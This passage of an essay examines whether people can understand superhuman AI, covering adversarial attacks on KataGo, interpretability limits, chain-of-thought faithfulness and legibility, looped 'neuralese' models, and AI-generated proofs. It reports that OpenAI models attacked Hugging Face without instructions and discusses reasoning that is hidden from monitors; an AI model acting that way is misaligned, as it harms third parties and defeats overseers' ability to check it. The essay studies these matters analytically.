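This suggests that people can learn some things beyond existing human knowledge, but the evidence is limited. Only four players took part and all of them had the lesson, so practice might explain some of the improvement. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, even if another move was just as good. The players also learned from examples rather than from a definition of the concept, so they may have picked up a feel for the positions without being able to explain the concept, like the students in Lille who built fast wheels.

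The test for teachability makes the study's results especially hard to generalise. Grandmasters saw only the concepts that the weaker program could learn from examples. The test therefore removed the knowledge most likely to be beyond people, so we cannot tell from the study how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond them.

### What Go programs failed to see

Superhuman programs can also lack ideas that ordinary players have. KataGo plays the board game Go better than any human professional. In the early 2020s, researchers trained another program solely to find weaknesses in KataGo. This program won most of its games against KataGo, though it played so badly otherwise that amateurs could beat it.

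Its most famous method is to let KataGo surround a small group of stones, then gradually surround KataGo's ring. KataGo makes no serious attempt to save the ring until it is too late, although a reasonably good human player would see the danger. A strong amateur who had studied the method used it to beat top programs repeatedly, without a computer's help during the games. Developers then trained KataGo against such attacks, which helped, but researchers found new versions that still worked.

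A natural explanation is that KataGo never learned the general concept of a group being in danger, which human players can apply to a group of any shape. It may instead have learned something that works for almost all the shapes that come up in normal games but fails for rings. But this is an inference from how it plays. KataGo might have the general concept and misapply it to rings. Only studying its internal workings could settle which explanation is right.

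In either case, the failure is a problem for Dennett's strategy of predicting a system's behavior by assuming it is rational. Anyone who assumed that KataGo wanted to win and could see what strong players see would have predicted almost all its moves fairly well, but would also have expected it to save the ring. People easily understood the mistake once they saw it, but KataGo's usual strong play gave them no reason to expect it.

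### How much have researchers explained?

A sceptic can object that researchers publish the mechanisms they manage to explain and leave out the rest. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that the examples they published are successes. Even in those examples, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. When Anthropic announced the work, it wrote that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

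Nobody has worked out what share of a large model's behaviour current methods can explain. One team succeeded with a quarter of the prompts it chose, but that does not mean it understands a quarter of what the model does. The 10% figure from Gurnee and colleagues measures variation in the model's internal numbers, not behaviour, and a small part of that variation can matter a great deal. In 90 two-step questions, they split the model's representation of the unspoken step into a part the model could report and a much larger remainder. Swapping the reportable part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when they stopped it from acting through the reportable part.

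The explanations researchers publish are more than plausible stories. Lindsey and colleagues labelled their features before testing the effects of changing them. If "spider" had been a label for a meaningless pattern, replacing it with "ant" would probably not have produced the answer of six legs. The sceptic's point is still a good one, because the mechanisms found may be real but not typical.

The methods may also be biased towards ideas that people already have. Gurnee and colleagues' method has one pattern for each word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary, so it cannot directly show a concept that has no name. If a model had found the unnamed factor that Cappelen and Dever imagined behind a community's early deaths, the method might list a few loosely related words or miss it. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes get lists of words they can't make sense of, and they don't know whether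 these are noise, concepts without a short name, or something meaningful they have failed to recognise.

Someone may eventually make sense of such lists, as happened with clock multiplication. But even if every part of a large model had a simple explanation, there might be too many parts for anyone to learn. A person who spent one minute on each of the 30 million features in Lindsey and colleagues' stand-in would need 57 years without sleep, and would still have to work out how the features affect one another.

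## Does the reasoning a model writes down carry its capability?

Reading what a model writes before it answers is much quicker than tracing millions of features inside it. If the text is how the model reached its answer, people can follow even a very capable system by reading it. Unlike Claude's mistaken account of how it does addition, a chain of thought comes before the answer and becomes part of the model's input, so it can affect what the model does next.

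Models do better at mathematics, programming and planning when they write out their working first. This could be because each written step builds on the last, as in a proof, or because writing more gives the model extra computation, regardless of the text's content. If the second explanation is right, a model could become more capable while its written reasoning turned into nonsense.

### The working for a different maze

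*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested these explanations on a task where a program can check every step. A network receives a maze on a 30 × 30 grid and must list the moves from the start to the goal.

The working came from A-star, a standard search algorithm. For each cell it reaches, A-star adds the number of steps taken so far to the number still needed if there were no walls, and it explores the cell with the lowest total first. Suppose the start is at (2, 2) and the goal is at (5, 4). Moving right to (3, 2) takes one step and leaves at least four, for a total of 5. Moving left to (1, 2) takes one step and leaves at least six, for a total of 7, so A-star explores the right-hand cell first. A trace records each cell when the algorithm adds it to its list and again when it finishes with it.

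The researchers trained networks from scratch, each with about 380 million weights, on 500,000 mazes. They trained one network on only mazes and solutions, and another with the correct trace before each solution. They shuffled the traces for a third, so each maze came with the trace for a different maze, followed by the correct solution to the original maze. All the training mazes came from Wilson's algorithm, which never produces loops. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 new mazes of each kind that each network solved.

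| Test mazes | Solutions only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (as in training) | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Kruskal (no loops, many short dead ends) | 6.9 | 83.2 | 85.0 |
| Depth-first (no loops, long corridors) | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Drunkard's walk (caves with loops) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Random walls (loops possible) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

So the written reasoning helped a great deal even when it belonged to a different maze. The difference between swapped and correct traces was larger for networks trained on mazes with random walls. With swapped traces, the network solved 89.1% of new mazes of that kind and 95.4% of the caves, compared with 56.2% and 62.1% with correct traces.

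The networks trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given, while those trained on correct traces usually did. When the Wilson network solved a familiar kind of maze, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time, even though a single wrong step makes a trace invalid. In other tests, correct solutions had valid traces less often. In a smaller experiment, a network's accuracy fell from 67.8% to 16.2% on mazes that needed longer searches than any it had trained on, and only about half of its correct solutions followed a valid trace. Reward training raised the random-walls network's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1% but lowered the share of correct solutions with valid traces from 81.1% to 43.4%.

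It isn't clear why irrelevant reasoning helps so much. When Valmeekam and colleagues replaced only some of the traces, accuracy first fell, then recovered as they replaced more. They suggest that consistency matters more than meaning.

So a network trained from scratch on one narrow task doesn't need its written text to make sense as steps toward a solution. Valmeekam and colleagues also retrained an existing model with 8 billion weights and report broadly similar results. This weakens the argument that large language models might be different because they have already learned from a vast amount of meaningful writing. But in both cases the researchers chose the reasoning traces used for training. A model that learns its own way of reasoning from reward could still come to rely on what it writes.

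### Thinking or mumbling

Several of the same researchers want people to stop calling this text "reasoning" or "thinking", names they think give users false confidence. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) accept that the text improves performance, but ask whether it leads to the answer logically or merely makes the answer more likely. One of their examples is DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model that sometimes wrote "aha" in the middle of a problem. A person who says "aha" has usually just realised something, but Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the model has no such internal state, and that the only change is one more word in its input.

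That goes too far. Something in the network's internal numbers made "aha" a likely next word, and those numbers may have encoded that an earlier step was wrong. Finding out whether they did requires studying the network's internal mechanism, because the word alone is not enough evidence.

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes Kambhampati's own hypothesis, which is that a model retrieves something close to the answer from what it has learned, and that the intermediate text works like mumbling to jog one's memory. The article gives two other findings that fit this. Researchers at New York University showed in 2024 that rows of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. In 2025 a team from Northeastern University and Berkeley found that between 30% and 60% of the steps open models wrote on mathematics questions had minimal effect on their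 answers. (The rest presumably did have some effect.)

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that a well-known critical study by Apple researchers was wrong because of a training quirk in now-obsolete models. He says OpenAI's models reason as a human would, and that anyone can check this by reading the chain of thought behind a recent proof. But OpenAI had released only a summary of that chain of thought, which two experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

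A better reply is based on how the networks are built. A large language model has a fixed number of layers, probably around 100 according to *The Specter Of Neuralese*, which limits how many consecutive steps it can do before it must produce the next piece of text. It can use the internal numbers computed for earlier pieces when producing later ones, but the last layers' results can reach the first layers only as text. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than the network has layers, the text has to carry intermediate results.

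Dots cannot carry intermediate results forward, because a dot is the same whatever the network has computed. They only let the network do more calculations in parallel. The maze experiment may also be a special case, since the solution is a list of moves and the network can build on the ones it has already written. So these experiments don't show that a model could solve a long, hard problem with meaningless text.

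Investigators have also found the text informative. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*). Reading them would not have helped if the text had nothing to do with what the models did.

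The argument from depth applies only to what a model cannot work out within its layers. Anthropic researchers tested simpler cases in 2025 by slipping hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it about 25% of the time and R1's about 39%. Using a hint takes little reasoning, so a model can do it without writing anything down. The argument also doesn't show that text carrying results must be readable, since a model could in principle write them in its own code.

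### The garbled reasoning that a re-run mostly removed

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, gave 14 models graduate-level science questions and had another model grade how hard their reasoning was to read. Of the ten reasoning models, all but the six Claude models sometimes drifted into random words, nonsensical phrases and foreign characters, then returned to clear prose for the final answer. R1 had an average illegibility score of about 4.3, and its reasoning about chemistry might break off into an unrelated surname or part of a Hungarian word. DeepSeek had made R1 by reward training an earlier model that almost never did this, so the training seemed to be responsible.

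Jose then tested whether the garbled parts were useful. With QwQ, another open reasoning model, Jose cut off each chain of thought where it became illegible and made the model answer from what was left. Wrong answers rose by 36%. Yet across 100 attempts at each question, the garbled attempts were right about as often as the readable ones (the average correlation was 0.06). Jose concluded that the garbled text probably helped the model, but was probably no better than plain language.

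The cutting test was weaker than it looked. Suppose a model writes that 17 × 6 is 102, then some nonsense, then that 102 − 35 is 67. Cutting at the nonsense also removes the second calculation, so the model may do worse even if the nonsense was useless.

A bigger problem emerged when another researcher re-ran the R1 part with Jose's code and settings but a different hosting company. R1's weights are public, so many companies offer it on their own servers, and Jose's requests had all gone to one of them. In the re-run, R1's average illegibility score fell from about 4.3 to 2.3. A fifth of the original responses had scored 7 or more, but none of the new ones scored above 5. The share of correct answers rose from 36.6% to 40.5%, and the share of wrong answers fell from 40.3% to 28.8%, with the rest partly correct. Of the 60 most garbled original responses, 42 had ended in wrong answers. The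 most likely explanation is that the first company was running the model badly, which garbled its reasoning and made it less accurate.

Jose found the re-run convincing and conceded that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose also mentioned feedback that the grading model had given high scores to some reasoning that was hard to follow but not illegible.

The R1 scores are therefore no longer evidence that reward training makes reasoning unreadable. The QwQ results may still hold, and Jose thinks they depend less on which company runs the model, but isn't sure. In a later test, someone gave QwQ complete chains of thought to answer from. QwQ answered correctly more often when the chains were more garbled, but this advantage disappeared after controlling for length.

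*What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports that people have observed illegible reasoning in OpenAI's models, but it also describes trouble reproducing it in open ones. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes a project that trained smaller models on mathematics. According to its summary, several training methods produced high accuracy along with nonsensical text, especially methods that made the models choose their words more randomly. Models can therefore give good answers while writing garbled reasoning, but neither study shows that garbled text lets a model do anything that readable text would not.

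### Reasoning without words

A network might gain more by keeping its intermediate results as internal numbers instead of turning them into words. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information. A list of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 65,536 bits, though a network would use only a fraction of that.

In 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a language model that passes its internal numbers through the same block of layers repeatedly before it writes the next piece of text. Running a block of four layers 32 times gives 128 consecutive steps but needs the weights of only four layers. According to *BDH-CQ* (2026), models of this kind can do better on some reasoning tests when they repeat the block more often. *Think Deep, Speak Once* (2026) describes Coconut, a design that feeds the network's last list of internal numbers back in where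 the next word would normally go. This list can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written word usually commits the model to one.

So far, looping seems to help with some tasks much more than others. The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory* reports on a German team that trained a 12-layer model to repeat each layer up to three times. The model scored 22% higher on mathematics than the same model without loops, and 6.4% higher than a 36-layer model that used as much computation. Loops hardly helped with everyday knowledge, which a model has to store. These models were small, with about 200 million weights. Developers also can't expect a finished model to improve just because they add loops. Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* describes a firm's own unreviewed test in October 2026, which found no gain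 from repeating some middle layers of two larger models without retraining them.

The most prominent example in late 2026 is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Kahn reports that OpenAI looped part of the model, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. A looped model can still write a chain of thought, and Astra does. Some safety researchers worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might loop more. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt as writing that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

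OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, doubts that looping explains the change. 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, a Chinese edition of the essay, gives his alternative explanation, that the chains of thought are shorter because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and so needs less scratch paper. It also reports Pachocki's claim that the depth of computation in today's leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, Astra still has to write out the results of long calculations as text. Outsiders cannot yet tell how much of its ability comes from looping.

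Reasoning without words may still have a structure that people can find. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) tested small models on problems that require following a chain of links through a network of points. The researchers made pairs of problems that differed only in where two links led at a chosen depth, then compared the models' internal states at each step. In one model design, the states differed in the pattern expected of a search that moves forward one link at a time, and transplanting a state from one problem into the other could switch the answer. That model wrote no reasoning trace, but the researchers could partly explain how it worked.

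### Can a weaker reader use the working?

Even when a model writes ordinary sentences, a less capable reader may not be able to follow its reasoning. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether weak models could finish reasoning that a stronger model had started. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, law-school logic puzzles and graduate-level science. They showed two small models progressively more of traces that ended in the right answer, and scored each trace by averaging the small models' accuracy across the portions shown. A trace would score 0.5 if a small model failed after seeing a quarter and half of it, but succeeded after seeing three-quarters and all of it.

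The most accurate model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, solved 81% of the problems, but its reasoning traces were the second least useful to the weak models that read them. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between a model's accuracy and the usefulness of its traces, and conclude that current training produces reasoning that works for strong models but teaches weak ones little. Their evidence for a general trend is thin. Kimi K2 Thinking, the third most accurate model, had the most useful traces, and R1, which was about as accurate, had the third most useful. Ranking all 12 models on both measures gives a correlation of only about −0.17, which could easily be chance.

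Length mattered more. Traces averaged 686 tokens for Gemma 3 12B and 5,716 for OpenReasoning-32B, and longer traces generally helped weak readers more. The rankings stayed similar when the researchers used only the working before the answer first appeared, so longer traces didn't help just by giving away the answer early. A strong model can save time by skipping steps it finds easy, but a weaker reader may need those steps.

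Roytburg and colleagues also asked weak models to judge whether a trace was correct. In mathematics, the weak models judged more accurately when the traces came from models whose traces had scored well for usefulness. In science, this link disappeared after controlling for length, probably because the weak models didn't know enough facts to spot a false one. All the readers were language models, so the study does not show how well people would do.

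### What it costs to be readable

In an earlier experiment that did include people, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner and Chen (2024) found that rewarding a model only for right answers to school mathematics problems could make its solutions harder to check. They then trained a small model to predict whether a solution was correct, and rewarded the larger model for correct solutions that the small one accepted. As this training continued, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the larger model's solutions.

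The model was also less accurate than one trained only to be right. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that it solved 60% of the problems, while the model trained only to be right solved 80%. In their own version, which used a weaker model from 2023, the figures were 22.3% and 57.0%. They admit that part of this gap may be because the readable model had no room to work before writing its solution.

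Kim and Lee avoided the loss by dividing the job between two models. One learned only to get answers right, and the other learned to rewrite the first model's solutions in a form that a small model could check. Together the two models scored 56.9%, almost the same as the first model alone. Kim and Lee thought the rewritten solutions were shorter and better structured, but did not test whether people found them easier to follow. A rewritten solution only has to match the original's final answer, so it need not describe how the first model found that answer.

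## Can a result be known without being understood? Machine-made mathematics

A mathematical proof has to justify its result on its own, so nobody needs to know how the result was found. A good proof also helps readers understand why the result is true, but a proof can be correct without doing this. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems helped to produce proofs that most experts accept as correct but nobody yet fully understands.

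### Proofs that nobody can survey

The dispute over such proofs began with the four-colour theorem. Appel and Haken supposed that some map needs five colours, and considered the smallest such map. They showed that it must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. For each arrangement, a computer checked that any map containing it could be shrunk to a smaller map that also needs five colours. That contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours. Although this outline is easy to follow, the computer's checks are too long for anyone to work through by hand.

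In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the four-colour theorem as proved would change what "proof" means. He held that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read through all of it and check it. People believed the theorem partly because they trusted a machine, much as physicists trust an instrument, so Tymoczko concluded that it rests partly on experiment. Paul Teller, another philosopher, replied that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that being surveyable isn't part of what makes it a proof. Some proofs by humans had already strained Tymoczko's standard. The classification of the finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry, fills roughly 10,000 pages by about a hundred mathematicians, and hardly anyone has read them all.

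In the same year the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that proof is a social process. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem, they said, because colleagues read its proof, explain it at a blackboard, shorten it, generalise it and use it in their own work, which tends to expose mistakes. They were arguing against the project of proving computer programs correct. They thought such proofs were so long and dull that nobody would read them, so the social process would never start.

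People wouldn't read these proofs, but a program can check a million dull steps as reliably as ten. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, completed a version of the four-colour proof that a computer could check in full, including the calculations. A sceptic then had to trust only a checker much smaller than Appel and Haken's program, and not that program itself.

### What the checker checks

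To write a formal proof, a person or an AI spells out every step in a language such as Lean. A small part of Lean called the kernel accepts a step only if one of its fixed rules allows it. For instance, one rule allows the step from "*n* is even" and "if *n* is even, then *n*² is even" to "*n*² is even". The kernel might have bugs, so programmers have written versions of it in several programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. Most Lean proofs draw on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems.

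If the kernel accepts a proof, the proof's conclusion follows from the axioms. But that conclusion may not be what people wanted to prove. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give an example that looks trivial. Suppose a textbook defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which *x* + *y* = *n* has no solution in natural numbers. No such number exists, because *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 is always a solution. A careful reader would reject the definition. But Lean's usual function for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so *n* is 0 in Lean, and the kernel correctly accepts theorems about *n* even though the textbook's author didn't mean 0.

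Mismatches like this also happen on a large scale. In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into 45,000 verified Lean declarations. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user whom Bastounis and colleagues quote, looked at one book in which the project claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements. He couldn't find any formalised statement without a fatal error.

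Eight days before the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posted four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists them. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile without errors? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? Computers can answer all but the first. As Perlis wrote, "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means," so someone has to read the statement and know what mathematicians meant by it.

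Bastounis and colleagues go further and argue that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because deciding whether a definition succeeds can be harder than any problem a computer can solve. But their claim is about all possible texts, and people can still check the statement of a particular theorem, which may be a few lines long even if the proof runs to millions.

### A certain theorem and an uncertain paper

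The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly must continue to do so or can speed up without limit in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the speed can grow without limit. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started work. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify a version in Lean. In the solution, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that shrinks, stretches thin and spins faster and faster, while its energy stays finite.

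The official problem allows an outside force, but according to Scientific American, most experts leave it out when stating the problem because they assumed it made no difference. So OpenAI's proof answers the question the Clay Institute asked, but not quite the one many mathematicians had in mind. Lean could not have detected this, because the difference is between two informal versions of the question. Understanding AI reports that on 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's. According to Torres, a proof announced that day does without the force, and Terence Tao described it as readable but incomplete.

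OpenAI's own 166-page manuscript is complete, but few people would call it readable. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) collected mathematicians' opinions of it. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown, who uses AI in his own research, complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how an idea in one place feeds into others. Buckmaster called it "a terribly written paper". His opinion might seem biased, since he had been OpenAI's rival for the result and suspects that the company knew more about his work than it admits, but he also said that his own rushed papers weren't very well written.

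Even so, few mathematicians think the result is wrong, because the Lean version compiled. This is good evidence for the theorem but much weaker evidence for the manuscript, because its proofs differ in places from those in the Lean version.

Bastounis and colleagues give a small example of this. They wrote a wrong proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. Their proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 when *x* is 0, whereas the original expression equals 1. When they asked Astra to put this argument into Lean, it returned a correct proof based on the right factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted that proof, but the original argument was still wrong.

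They found a subtler difference in the Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the manuscript limits the size of a function and its first *m* derivatives, given limits on another function and its first *m* + 4 derivatives. The closest theorem in the Lean code reaches the same kind of conclusion but assumes limits on the first *m* + 5 derivatives. The manuscript's proof of the lemma breaks the function into waves. With four extra derivatives, the contribution of a wave of frequency *k* shrinks at least as fast as 1/*k*³. The number of waves with frequency near *k* is roughly proportional to *k*, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/*k*² over all *k*, which is finite. The Lean code uses terms that shrink like 1/*k*⁴ instead, which requires one more derivative.

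The manuscript's argument at this point is short enough to check by hand, and it looks sound. Other differences between the manuscript and the Lean code are harder to assess. To bound the effect of pressure, for example, the Lean code proves a different inequality by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues say the manuscript still needs ordinary refereeing, but they do not claim it is wrong. Lean has therefore checked only the formal proof OpenAI published, which few people could read, and not the manuscript written in mathematicians' language.

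### Seventeen million lines

For the Riemann hypothesis, there was at first no manuscript to compare with the code. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the zeta function, which takes complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part), is zero only at the negative even numbers and at numbers whose real part is ½. If he was right, the number of primes below any large number *x* differs from a standard estimate by not much more than the square root of *x*.

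On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, along with a generalised version that covers a family of related functions. He released 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He also said the written proof was more than 250,000 pages long. Three days later he admitted that the page count was a joke, as Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports, but several outlets had already repeated it.

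The formal statement was easier to trust because it was older than the proof. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe formalizing the theory of the zeta function for Mathlib, including a statement of the Riemann hypothesis. It says that if the function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of *s* is ½. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean has to assign one. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves this statement and not some easier one.

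Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran most of the other checks. He compiled every file and found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it doesn't covertly assume the hypothesis. Separately written checkers also accepted the proof, one of them in about three and a quarter minutes. Sutherland also tested whether the proof could be used to derive other statements already known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This is useful because a subtly wrong formal statement would probably fail to yield them. On 21 November the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib jointly certified the proof.

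Alpöge is frank that he could have done little of this alone. In his announcement, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says that he guided the search to the right setting but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he acknowledged limited mastery of some of the mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he doesn't yet understand all the arguments in his own proof. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understands it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

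Most people who know that Fermat's last theorem is true have never read its proof and couldn't follow it if they tried. They trust mathematicians who have. Someone who trusts Lean's verification of the Riemann hypothesis is in much the same position, and arguably a safer one, since several independent checkers are less likely than a tired referee to miss a gap. It would be odd to say that the first group knows Fermat's theorem is true but that this person doesn't know the Riemann hypothesis is. The difference is that people who accept Fermat's theorem are relying on mathematicians who understand the argument, while in late November 2026 people who accepted the Riemann hypothesis were relying on a program.

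That makes little difference to how confident anyone should be, or to anyone who only needs the theorem. The mathematician Ken Ono estimates that hundreds or thousands of papers assume the hypothesis, and their results no longer depend on a guess. It matters a great deal to someone who wants to go further, because understanding a proof, unlike knowing only that the theorem is true, lets her see which assumptions might be weakened and where else the method might work.

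### Must some proofs be long?

If the shortest proof of a theorem were too long for anyone to read, better writing would not help. A well-known argument in logic shows that this cannot be ruled out in general. Suppose we had a rule for calculating, from the length of a provable statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof. For example, the limit for a statement of 100 symbols might be a billion symbols. We could then find out whether any given statement is provable by listing every string of symbols up to the limit and having a program check whether any of them proves the statement. The list would be extremely long but finite, and if it contained no proof, the statement would have none.

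Such a search would tell us, for every computer program, whether it ever stops. If a program does stop, a complete record of its run can be turned into a proof that it does. If it never stops, no such proof exists, assuming that our axioms don't prove falsehoods. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether any given program stops, so the rule can't exist. Whatever formula we choose, whether 2ⁿ or something that grows far faster, there will be a provable statement of some length *n* whose shortest proof is longer than the formula allows.

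The argument shows only that extreme cases exist among infinitely many theorems, not that the Riemann hypothesis is one of them. Those theorems might be very long to state or of no interest to anyone. Every theorem has a shortest proof, but the argument does not establish whether the shortest proof of a particular theorem is ten pages long or ten million. That length also depends on the system in use. Kurt Gödel pointed out in 1936 that adding stronger axioms can make the proofs of some theorems enormously shorter.

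Once someone has proved a theorem, the shortest proof can be no longer than theirs. In principle we could find it by trying every shorter text, though no computer could ever finish. In practice people look for ways to tidy up the proof they have, and with the Riemann hypothesis this worked quickly. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, published a version with about 76,000 lines. At a minute a line and 2,000 working hours a year, the original would take about 145 years to read, and the new version less than eight months. Alpöge acknowledged that his code had contained many unnecessary developments. Nearly all the original's length came from the way he and Claude had built it rather than from the theorem.

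### Bad writing or a human limit?

Before the proof appeared, an interviewer spent about a year and a half asking mathematicians how they would feel about a verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody could understand. In Head Topics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, a Japanese account of these interviews, Litt distinguishes between proofs people may not understand because the author has explained them badly and proofs so complex that people couldn't read them in a lifetime.

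OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript looks badly explained. Mathematicians do read 166-page papers, but they complain that this one doesn't make clear what matters. Gómez-Serrano thinks it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". The Riemann proof seemed at first too complex to read in a lifetime, but after five days its length was no longer an obstacle.

Length isn't the only obstacle to understanding a proof, and a longer proof can be easier to read than a shorter one. Letovsky (2026) suggests in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* that shorter proofs are easier to understand, given a library of concepts their readers already know. This is often true, since a writer who uses the same pattern of reasoning fifty times can name it once and then refer to it by name. But the new Riemann proofs are a counterexample to any simple version of the rule. Sernau and colleagues published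 one version for compactness and another for readability, and the readable one is about 300,000 lines long, four times the length of the other.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, with help from several AI models, has drafted an explanation for human readers that divides the basic argument into 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes one of the central ideas, constructing objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. These properties conflict in ordinary whole numbers, where the only number between −1,000 and 1,000 that is divisible by 1,024 is 0. Rubinstein's draft of 22 November runs to 265 pages and still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results. Others have published prose versions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, written largely by AI, which no one has yet independently reviewed in full.

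In the announcement that thezvi quotes, Alpöge wrote that he had a strong intuition that the mathematics would be "massively simplified, likely immediately". Leo de Moura, who created Lean, thinks researchers can understand a machine-made proof by studying it one part at a time. The physicist Adam Brown hopes that AI will become better than people at both finding and explaining proofs.

Tao is more cautious, and points out that solving a problem doesn't always bring a clear explanation. His example is the four-colour theorem. In the 1990s another team cut the number of arrangements to 633, but mathematicians still check them by computer, and half a century after Appel and Haken nobody has found a conceptually clear proof. So Rubinstein and others may explain the overall plan of the Riemann proof but find that some parts have no explanation shorter than the calculation.

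Some mathematicians object to the whole direction of this work. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement arguing that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They warned that mass-producing "true/false" statements could "destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". De Millo, Lipton and Perlis expressed a similar fear in 1979, predicting that nobody would bother with long mechanical proofs.

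The Riemann proof is a poor example of what they feared. Within ten days people had shortened it, started to explain it and tried to extend it, which is much of what the three computer scientists meant by a social process. On 29 November a company called Axiom Math said it had extended the method to further functions, though its proof takes three outside results as axioms and nobody has yet confirmed that it states them correctly. Formal checking has become part of the process too. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that Buckmaster held back one of his results in September because Lean hadn't yet verified it. Official recognition still depends on people, because the Clay Institute will consider a prize only if mathematicians generally accept the solution at least two years after publication. Its president, Martin Bridson, says that it drew up its rules "in a pre-AI era", and the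 institute hasn't decided whether Alpöge should get the money, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

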